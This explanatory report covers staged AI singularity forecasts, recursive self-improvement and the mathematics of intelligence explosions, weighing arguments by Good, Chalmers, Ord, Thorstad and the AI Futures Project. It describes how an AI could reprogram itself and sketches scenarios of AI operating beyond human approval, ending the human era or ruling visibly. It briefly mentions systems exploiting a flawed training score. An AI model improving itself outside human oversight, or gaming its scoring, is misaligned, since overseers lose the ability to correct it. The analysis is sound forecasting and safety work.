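# Staged AI singularities and self-reprogramming AI: the evidence and assumptions behind the forecasts

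## What the stages are and how writers define them

An AI singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI-driven technical change becomes too fast for people to predict or direct. Many of the writers who forecast one expect it to come in stages, and they largely agree about the order. AI systems first match people across many kinds of work, then do the research that produces better AI systems, then redesign themselves faster than any human team could. The research stage distinguishes this sequence from ordinary invention, because an AI system that does AI research well speeds up the development of its successor. If the successor is an even better researcher, it can speed up the next round in turn. Writers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and the rapid rise in ability it might produce an intelligence explosion.

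The terms "intermediate singularity" and "later singularity" have no standard definitions. Authors divide the sequence at different points, and some of the best known divide it only once. In this report, AI at the intermediate stage is competent across many tasks and can do most or all AI research. At the later stage, it improves itself without people and surpasses top experts in nearly every field. These two abilities may not arrive together.

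### From one threshold to several

The idea began with a single threshold, the ultraintelligent machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined it as one that greatly outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an intelligence explosion to follow.

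Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. The argument depends only on a machine that is better than people at designing machines, but the definition also requires it to outdo every novelist and diplomat. Most later schemes add a stage for machines that meet the first requirement but not the second.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) described a sequence of milestones instead of a single threshold. Milestone A was the 1956 Dartmouth summer study group, which gave the field its name. Milestone B was a general theory of problem solving. Solomonoff expected a self-improving AI (C) and a machine that understands English (D) to follow B by five to ten years. The paper's abstract lists six future milestones, the last of which is machines with capacities well beyond those of a single human. Self-improvement comes early in this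 list, as a step toward passing human ability, whereas Good treated it as a consequence of passing it. The actual order has already differed somewhat from Solomonoff's, since language models now read English well but it would be hard to name a general theory of problem solving that preceded them.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, wrote in 1958 of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". According to the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Singularity* (2010), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the term its modern use in a 1983 opinion article and spread it more widely with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge's 1993 essay predicts the technological means to create superhuman intelligence and adds that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". Someone could accept the prediction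 about this capability and reject the one about its consequence for people.

By 2010 "singularity" had enough meanings that Chalmers sorted them into three senses. In the loose sense, it is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers considers the core sense to be one between these two, an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

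Chalmers also named three levels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the cleverest person alive, and "AI++" is as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. These definitions assume that any two systems can be ranked on a single measure of intelligence. Chalmers adopts this assumption for simplicity and grants that someone might deny it. Speed does not count, so a system that thinks the same thoughts twice as fast is not more intelligent. Chalmers argues that each level will follow "soon after" the one before, but stipulates that "soon after" can mean decades.

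*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) offers a definition that works for every measure of intelligence, which may suit readers who doubt that a single measure exists. A weak singularity occurs when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. A strong singularity occurs when machine intelligence, written A(t), grows without limit as the time t approaches some finite date n. The strong definition avoids disputes over which value of A counts as superintelligent, because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every value. Steady exponential growth eventually produces a weak singularity but never a strong one. Kendiukhov accepts that no physical system can satisfy the strong definition, in which the infinity is a mathematical way of marking a change of regime.

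### Stages defined by what a company would do

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, largely dropped the term "artificial general intelligence" as too vague. It defined its milestones more practically, by the work that an AI could take over. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) has five milestones, and three matter most.

An Automated Coder (AC) can do all of an AI company's programming. In the model's test, a present-day AI company removes every human coder and lets the system use 5% of its computing power. The system is an AC if the company then moves as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) describes the same stage as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

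A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also have what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Using 1% of the company's computing power, it must match a research staff whose members are all as good as the company's best researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) again describes a choice, in which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

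Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. To qualify, a system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs across the US economy, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any 10% of these jobs at once using half of the country's AI computing power, but it doesn't have to do the full 95% at once because there may be too few chips to run that many copies.

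The group defines the two remaining milestones by how far AI surpasses humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), for example, is AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

These definitions are much better than the older ones because an outsider could in principle check whether a company had met them. They are also weaker than their descriptions suggest. The 2025 text describes a SAR as "making all human researchers obsolete", yet the test only requires the AI to equal a human team that works without AI. A company whose AI passed could still make faster progress with people and AI together than with AI alone. The threshold is also lower than in the group's earlier work, where a SAR had to match the company's best researchers sped up thirtyfold and thirty times as numerous. Now it has to match them at their ordinary speed and number,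 so the group's old and new SAR dates are forecasts for different levels of capability.

The table sets the six schemes against the two labels.

| Scheme | Before the intermediate stage | Intermediate stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No name | No name | Ultraintelligent machine |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Theory of problem solving; self-improving AI; English comprehension | Machine of roughly human capacity | Machines well beyond a single human |
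| Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993 | No name | No name | Superhuman intelligence and the end of the human era |
| Chalmers, 2010 | AI, at its lowest | Between AI and AI+ | From AI+ up to AI++ |
| Kendiukhov, 2020 | No name | Weak singularity | Strong singularity, as a mathematical limit |
| AI Futures Project, 2025–26 | AC | SAR | TED-AI, then ASI |

Some of these placements are rough. An average person cannot do AI research, so a system that only just qualifies as AI in Chalmers's sense has not reached the intermediate stage. Kendiukhov's weak singularity comes earlier than its name suggests, because in the 2020 model it is the moment when AI takes over the job of building AI from human engineers. A SAR need not be broad, because a system could run an AI laboratory without being good at other work, such as law. TED-AI refers only to a level of ability. A company that owned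 one could still require people to approve each change to it, and the later stage would not have begun because the system would still depend on people.

### When different years are not a disagreement

Suppose three forecasters predict "the singularity" for 2028, 2035 and 2045. They may expect the same events at the same times and differ only in which event they call the singularity. The first might mean the automation of AI research, the second AI that outperforms experts in every field, and the third the point when new factories, medicines and power stations appear in the physical world.

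Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in 2016 that forecasts of "high-level machine intelligence" rarely define the level precisely, so they may concern "radically different things". It also pointed out that when a definition covers many occupations, a machine that reaches human level at the last one will probably already be far above human level at many of the others, because machines do not improve evenly. A forecast of when AI will be better than people at everything therefore depends on the tasks AI is worst at.

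In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people date when they talk about AI timelines. In order, they are the development of a system with particular capabilities, AI taking over AI research, effects in the physical world, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, visible rule by AI, and human extinction. Two of these dates can be far apart even in one group's forecasts. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought a SAR likely in 2027, but their odds of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

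How much the choice of event matters depends on how quickly one stage leads to the next, and writers disagree about that. Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI or beyond, because its owner would use it to build better AI. If so, the dates almost coincide, and it matters little which milestone a forecast names. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some runs went from SAR to ASI in months, while in others the intelligence explosion fizzled out and ASI was delayed until more computing power was available. Because of this uncertainty, Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of whether AI will soon automate AI research from whether an intelligence explosion would follow. After new evidence about AI research at Anthropic, Davidson moved strongly towards expecting the first, but only moderately towards expecting the second.

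### Three senses of "self-reprogramming"

Claims that an AI has "rewritten itself" vary as much as claims about the singularity, and telling them apart requires a few terms. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples or tasks, scores the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. In most products, the weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

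A model by itself only turns an input into an output. To make an agent, engineers add ordinary software, called scaffolding, that lets the model take actions such as running a program or searching the web, receive the results, and continue towards a goal over many steps. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

An AI could change any of these layers, though some are much harder to change than others. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* lists network architectures, training methods, data and scaffolding among the areas where better software could make AI more capable on existing chips.

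**Editing the code around the model.** The agent changes its own scaffolding, which includes its standing instructions, its tools, and how it stores notes or divides a job among copies of itself. It needs permission to write to the scaffolding's files. It can test a change by running the same tasks before and after, provided that the tasks resemble the work that matters and the agent cannot tamper with the scoring. The only computation required is running the model on those tasks, and one round can take minutes or hours. This kind of self-reprogramming therefore takes the least computation and is the easiest to demonstrate. Because the model itself stays the same, better scaffolding can only bring out ability that the weights already hold, so the gains eventually run out.

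To change its own weights, a system would in practice have to run further training on itself, because nobody knows how to improve a large model much by editing billions of numbers directly. It would need the file of weights, which companies guard closely, training software, and suitable data or a score to train against. It would also need enough specialised chips to hold and update the whole network for hours or weeks, depending on the scale. Testing the result is harder than testing a change to scaffolding, because training that improves one skill can damage another that nobody thought to measure, and a system that trains against a flawed score becomes good at exploiting the flaw. A reliable test therefore has to include many tasks that were not used in training.

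**Designing and training a successor.** The system makes a new model and leaves itself unchanged. It would choose the architecture, data and training method, test its ideas in small experiments, and then start a large training run. It would need control of a laboratory's research budget and the computing power of a frontier AI company, and the large run alone can take months. Testing is also hardest at this stage, because small experiments have to predict how a much larger model will behave. Davidson notes that some algorithms may show their worth only at greater scale, in which case experiments on small models would not find them, however clever the experiments were. For recursive self-improvement, the successor must be better at making the next model, not just score better in general.

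Most staged forecasts depend on this third kind of change, so training time slows the progress they predict. An AI researcher may discover a better training method in an afternoon, but no model benefits until someone trains one with it. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their model in 2026, which lowered its estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

### Effective compute and two measures of speed

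Progress in AI comes from larger training runs and better methods, and forecasters want a single quantity that covers both. The usual one is effective compute, which is the training computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If a new method reaches last year's level of ability with a third of the computation, the efficiency gain is three. If a developer also doubles its training computation, effective compute rises sixfold. This measure treats the efficiency gain as one number, but a method that saves two-thirds of the computation on a small model might save more on a large one, or nothing.

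Two further quantities are easy to confuse, and mixing them up can change a forecast by years. Labour uplift is how much AI helps researchers, and acceleration of progress is how much faster AI is improving than in some earlier period.

Even "labour uplift" needs care. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which responds to a productivity figure that Anthropic published with its Mythos Preview model, separates four things that such a figure might mean:

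- how many times faster the staff would have to work, without AI, for the company to do equally well;
- how many times larger the staff would have to be;
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI;
- what share of the work AI did, for instance the share of lines of code.

In this report, labour uplift means the faster-staff measure. The other three measures usually give higher numbers for the same situation. Doubling the headcount helps less than doubling everyone's speed, since a larger staff cannot always divide the work. Last week's work is a poor guide because people who have AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, considers the possibility that AI speeds people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code. If that code is worth 10% as much, working twenty times faster only doubles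 the value of what people produce.

Converting labour uplift to acceleration takes two more steps, each of which lowers the number. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is of no use without researchers to think of experiments worth running. Redwood Research models this by making research speed proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, staff who work four times as fast speed up research by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15.

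The other step accounts for better methods being only part of progress. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of progress to them and the remaining third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. A fourfold labour uplift therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75. On the same assumptions, doubling the pace of progress would take a labour uplift of about 5.3.

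Redwood Research makes plain that the exponent is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. With a labour exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.55, the same fourfold uplift gives an acceleration of about 2.1, and with 0.3 it gives about 1.3. Redwood Research calls both exponents somewhat plausible. METR's estimate of the labour uplift needed to double the pace of research and development is nearly the same as Redwood Research's. METR guesses about 3.5, while Redwood Research's figure is 5.3 because it includes the contribution of larger training runs, which METR leaves out. Redwood Research's formula also gives a doubling of research speed at 3.5.

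An acceleration figure also depends on its baseline and on what caused the change. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold that Anthropic has set for itself. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from a larger supply of chips. Against a slower baseline, the company would reach the threshold sooner. Lifland and colleagues read METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as implying that AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, and they stress that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Redwood Research's formula, staff would have to work about 3.7 times as fast to make progress 1.7 times as fast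 through labour alone.

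## The theoretical case that self-improvement would accelerate

No AI system has yet gone through many rounds of improving itself without help, so the case that such a process would accelerate has rested mainly on argument since 1965. Good's version has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
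3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.

This conclusion is about how the machine compares with people, but self-improvement requires the machine to design something better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is within the range of what people can design, so a designer who can go beyond that range can make something better. The first machine is such a designer, so it can make something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each of its successors.

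Chalmers also set out a longer argument about the three levels, from human-level AI through AI+ to the far more intelligent AI++:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. AI+ will follow within decades of AI.
3. AI++ will follow within decades of AI+.

Each premise assumes that nothing stops the builders. War or a shortage of resources could stop them, but Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines, will choose not to continue.

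### The premise that carries the weight

Progress since 2010 has made Chalmers's first two premises easier to accept. Chalmers supports the premise of human-level AI by noting that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that the brain seems to be a physical mechanism that software could in principle imitate. The step to AI+ depends on people reaching AI by a method they can extend. Engineers can usually improve programs and training methods, whereas having children also produces human-level intelligence but people don't get more intelligent children by refining the method.

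The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build intelligence. If the thesis holds, a designer that is 10% better produces a design that is at least 10% better.

If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the 49th machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. If the improvements instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine still designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than those people. Good's three steps are consistent with both series, so they do not establish an explosion without a further assumption about the size of the improvements.

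The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection to Chalmers's paper. In a reply to critics, Chalmers answered that the argument stipulates a minimum gain per generation, so a series of shrinking gains does not fit its definitions. That is correct, but it leaves open whether real machines would meet that minimum. Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis the key issue and admits he has no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible. None of the 26 commentaries on the original paper concentrated on the thesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known defenders of the intelligence explosion, also treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

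A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks parodied the argument for an intelligence explosion. If we taught someone to teach better than any existing teacher, this "superteacher" could produce even better teachers, since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this, and the likely flaw is the assumption that each improvement produces a proportional one in the next generation. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of pupils' brains would probably shrink the gains further. AI design may differ from teaching in these respects, but that needs evidence.

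### The growth equation

One equation covers all these possibilities. Let A be AI ability, and suppose that AI does the research, so that the speed at which A rises depends on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

Here k sets the overall pace, and e measures how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^e. As AI becomes more able, this rate rises if e is positive, stays the same if e is zero, and falls if e is negative.

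If k = 1 and A starts at 1, the solution for any nonzero e is A = (1 − et)^(−1/e). When e is positive, the term in brackets reaches zero at t = 1/e and A goes to infinity. Kendiukhov's model gives the same date for these values.

| e | A at t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 9 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | infinite | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 2.87 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 10 billion | infinite |
| 0 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 148 | 8,100 | 22,000 |
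| −0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 12.3 | 30.3 | 36 |

The length of one time unit depends on how fast ability is growing at the start. If ability is initially doubling at a rate of once a year, one unit is about 17 months, so modeled ability becomes infinite after 2.9 years for e = 0.5 and 14.4 years for e = 0.1.

With e = 0.5, most of the growth comes near the end. Ability is 4 at the halfway point, 400 at t = 1.9 and 40,000 at t = 1.99. With e = 0, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. The proportionality thesis gives this curve if each generation takes equally long and gains no more than the thesis requires. With e = −0.5, the solution is A = (1 + t/2)^2, which rises forever, though each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

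Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinite quantities in these models to occur. Exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, and Ord thinks the same could be true of growth that heads for infinity. An equation for such growth could describe AI progress well across a huge range of ability and then fail. On this reading, some factor missing from the equation must start to limit growth before the date at which the equation reaches infinity.

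*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2024), describes an earlier example. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues published a model of world population in which the number of people became infinite in 2026. The population growth rate had been rising, but it began to fall around 1970.

### Time round the loop

The equation assumes that each tiny gain in ability speeds up research immediately. In practice, most gains take effect only with the next round of training. Ord calls the length of one cycle of self-improvement the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular, that is, reach infinity at a finite date.

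If each generation takes six months and doubles ability, growth is exponential, and after five years ability is 1,024 times its starting level. Suppose returns are much steeper, so that each generation adds the square of current ability to the total. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2 after six months, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million in the following generations, and it passes ten trillion after three years. The growth equation with e = 1 has the same returns but no wait between generations, and it gives infinite ability after six months. With the fixed wait, ability is finite at every date, however steep the returns, because only a finite number of generations can finish by then and each adds a finite amount.

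This growth is faster than any exponential but has no vertical asymptote, meaning no date at which the curve goes to infinity. Models without a wait can also produce it. Kendiukhov and Ord both give the example dA/dt = A ln A, in which ability grows as an exponential of an exponential. In those models, however, it occurs only in a narrow range of cases between ordinary exponential growth and singular growth, whereas any model with fixed generations and sufficiently rising returns produces it.

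Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if each round of improvement takes less time than the last, as in Solomonoff's 1985 model. Suppose that doubling computing speed takes two years of research and that AI does the research. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years.

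Ord proves that growth is singular, meaning that ability reaches infinity in a finite time, exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and ability rises without limit. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, generation times approach zero but their total has no limit, so ability stays finite at every point in time, even if each generation multiplies it by an astronomical factor. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the generations together take about 101 years, and ability reaches infinity in that time even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to it.

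Ord thinks it very unlikely that the loop could be shortened indefinitely. Changes to scaffolding can take seconds, but their gains run out, and better training methods take months to produce results. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. If the loop started at six months and got 10% shorter each time, with no lower limit, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. If it could not take less than a month, it would reach that floor after a little over four years. If each generation doubled ability, growth from then on would be exponential, with ability doubling every month.

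Ord therefore expects that in an intelligence explosion, AI ability would first grow at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI shortened the improvement loop, then grow exponentially at machine speed, and finally level off.

AI-driven progress could be dangerous even without an asymptote. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

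### Reasons to expect shrinking gains

Thorstad objects to the growth assumption itself, that AI ability will grow exponentially or faster until machines surpass people by roughly as much as people surpass mice. Thorstad argues that so unusual a claim needs unusually good evidence, and that past rapid growth is not enough because rapid growth often slows. Chalmers had already weakened the claim somewhat. The proportionality thesis only needs to hold for some kind of system, and for enough generations to reach AI++. That is still demanding if it takes dozens of generations. The later stage, AI that surpasses top experts in nearly every field, would need far fewer, so the objection has less force against it than against AI++.

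Thorstad's second objection is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and the remaining ones take more work. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount yielded fewer than one. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because the industry put far more people and money into research. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem, because the remaining discoveries would still be harder to make.

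The best reply is consistent with all of this. In a standard economic model that Ord sets out, the rate of progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, which is positive, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in this model is slower than exponential. But suppose A is the efficiency of AI software and AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency then lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. The rate of progress becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so e in the growth equation is λ − β.

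If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, then e is 0.2 and growth is explosive even though every idea is harder to find than the last. If β is 1, e is −0.2 and the growth rate falls. Thorstad is right that progress slows as ideas get harder to find, but whether this slowing prevents an explosion depends on which exponent is larger, and economists have tried to measure both. Ord acknowledges that the reply is limited because AI researchers in this model become more numerous without becoming cleverer, so it describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence.

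The next objection is that bottlenecks would limit acceleration. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Improving AI has many parts, including mines, chip factories and power stations, and one slow part can hold up the rest. Ord's analysis supports Thorstad here, because a part that nobody can speed up sets a minimum generation time. This minimum limits the rate of growth but does not stop growth, and a tenfold speedup would still allow a decade of progress every year.

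Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow growth. Chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, new factories cost billions of dollars, and by 2019 the smallest transistors were only about ten times as wide as an atom. The usual reply is that the ultimate limits are very far away. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) argues that today's computers fall so far short of what physics allows that reaching those limits would transform the world anyway. But Thorstad is mainly concerned with delays before those limits are reached, while engineers look for a method to replace one that no longer yields improvements. Ord lists several ceilings that AI could hit well below the limits of physics, such as the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and a lack of suitable training data.

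### How well the growth premise is supported

Thorstad's most damaging criticism concerns the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers offers one historical example. He argues that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and provides little evidence about whether high returns would last.

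The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) similarly argues that becoming better at a task is different from becoming better at improving. A system that learned to recognise speech did not thereby improve its learning algorithm, and people had made every advance in such algorithms.

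Chalmers's 2010 paper gives a partial answer by dropping intelligence from the argument. The argument then needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. An AI that is better at programming could write an AI that is better still. This repairs the logic, but the argument loses its evidence, because Turing's computers could not design anything. Walsh's evidence is also out of date. Ord lists cases in which AI has found better training algorithms, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. These cases show that AI can contribute to its own improvement, but not that the contributions grow in proportion to its ability.

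Thorstad finds the same weakness in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential book. Bostrom treats the rate of progress as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further gains. If effort rises in proportion to AI's intelligence and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it, the result is the growth equation with e = 1. As evidence that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom says that computing power, together with software advances, had doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But the eighteenfold fall in chip-research productivity means that each doubling took far more effort than before, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising. Bostrom's other scenarios, such as training AI on larger collections of text, are plausible ways to improve a system, but Thorstad sees no reason to think they would sustain an explosion.

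Thorstad's argument is stronger on this point. Chalmers and Bostrom show that an explosion would follow from their premises, but they offer very little evidence for the premise about returns. That premise could still be true, and Thorstad's evidence against it comes mostly from fields such as crop breeding and drug discovery, where the products of research do not carry out further research.

### Measuring intelligence

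Thorstad adds that large increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in performance. The leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thompson and colleagues, whose 2022 survey Thorstad cites, found that the computing power used for chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration had grown exponentially, while performance had improved only linearly.

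Part of this pattern depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, which Ord notes are essentially the logarithm of a player's strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so the same progress in chess programs is linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds of winning. The other fields lack such an obvious second scale, so this reply is weaker for them.

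Walsh makes the general point that intelligence growing exponentially on one scale grows only linearly on a scale that records its logarithm. In the growth equation, the same machines would have e = 0 on the first scale and e = −1 on the second, so a value of e can be interpreted only if we know what A measures.

Ord replies that singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does so on the same date, so taking logarithms can neither create nor remove a singularity. The reply fails when one of the scales has a maximum. Hutter imagines a chess program whose skill, I, rises steadily towards 1, which represents perfect play. If its skill is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, the score goes to infinity when the program reaches perfection. Ord gives a more practical example, in which the average time between an AI's mistakes becomes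 infinite when its accuracy reaches 100%. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI can complete, behave somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

There is a similar gap between the intermediate stage and the later one. Even if the ability to do AI research grew explosively, other abilities would grow with it only if they were linked to it. Chalmers considers the strength of these links an open question but suspects they would be strong enough, partly because an AI that was poor at some kind of work might still be good at designing another AI to do it.

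### Whether there is room above human intelligence

Hutter and Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version gives every possible agent a score between 0 and 1. Intelligence in this sense has a maximum, reached by AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. Hutter asks how close people already are to that maximum. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a careful child could play perfectly, and no machine could do better. The real world is much richer, and Hutter doubts that people are near the maximum, but he cannot rule it out. He adds that even a small lead near the maximum might be decisive, as a fraction of a second is in a race.

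Chalmers replies that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of possible intelligence. This is a good reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it doesn't establish how far or how hard that would be to achieve.

Walsh also doubts that the human level is a special threshold after which progress takes off. The usual argument for such a threshold is that people are the first creatures able to design intelligence. Walsh says this assumes the conclusion, because being able to design an AI does not guarantee being able to design one that can start an intelligence explosion. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites the physicist Max Tegmark's reply that people can redesign their "software" by learning but cannot redesign their brains, whereas an AI could redesign its hardware too. This difference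 explains why AI might improve quickly, but not why the process should begin at the human level.

Even if AI had little room to become more intelligent than people, it might make up for this by thinking faster. Everitt and colleagues report Bostrom's argument that an AI might think up to a million times as fast as a person, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. Chalmers likewise imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Such a being would far outperform any person in practice, even if people could understand all its thoughts. Walsh objects that a dog that thought faster would still not play chess, and Hutter agrees that speed and intelligence are different things, but a dog is a poor comparison for a system that can already do research. A faster system would still have to wait for experiments and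 training runs, which set a minimum time for producing each new generation.

Walsh also argues from the theory of computation. For some problems, the work doubles with every item added, so a computer a thousand times as powerful can handle only about ten more items. Other problems cannot be solved at any speed. Chalmers had already answered a related objection by pointing out that mice, ordinary people and Einstein may all be subject to the same computational limits, yet differ enormously in intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered all six of Walsh's arguments by matching them to points in an earlier paper, which had also considered the evidence in favour and leaned towards expecting a singularity.

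### Why theory cannot choose the curve

Mathematically, if gains feed back without delay, the sign of e determines whether growth explodes or slows. If each generation takes at least some fixed minimum time, ability cannot become infinite by any finite date. Whether AI research meets these conditions depends on chips, training runs and the supply of good ideas.

Past trends give little indication of whether self-improvement would accelerate. Kendiukhov points out that while people do the research, the researchers' ability hardly changes, so AI improves exponentially whatever the value of e. Decades of steady progress in computing are therefore equally consistent with explosive and slowing progress in the future. Useful evidence has to come from the period in which AI takes over the research, and Kendiukhov expects this handover to be gradual enough for any acceleration to show before the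 handover is complete.

Even then, measurements over a limited period would not be conclusive. Ord gives the example of an ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In the standard economic models, a rising growth rate means that the curve will eventually reach infinity. But if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the curve would never get there. Returns that are high now could also fall later, and returns that are low now could rise.

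Small errors matter as well. At t = 1 in the table, ability is 2.87 if e is 0.1 and 2.72 if e is 0. Current measures of AI ability cannot reliably detect this difference of about 5%. By t = 9, ability is ten billion if e is 0.1 and about 8,100 if e is 0.

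## Estimates of how strong the feedback is

The two exponents in Ord's model determine whether AI research would speed itself up, and economists have tried to estimate both from the history of AI. The economist Charles Jones published the original version of the model in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists from a newly formed group called the Elasticity Institute, applies it to AI software. One version is:

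dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × R^m

A is the efficiency of the software, R is the amount of research, and k sets the pace. The exponent b (Ord's β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the exponent m (Ord's λ) measures how much extra research helps.

While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If R grows at a steady percentage rate, A eventually grows m/b times as fast. This ratio, called r, measures the returns to software research. If r is 1.4, each doubling of research brings 1.4 doublings of efficiency.

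If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A. As in Ord's version, growth then accelerates if m is larger than b, that is, if r is larger than 1. The Elasticity Institute economists call this "self-sustaining acceleration". With a fixed human staff, growth would accelerate only if b were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. The historical studies the economists cite suggest that discoveries do not have this effect.

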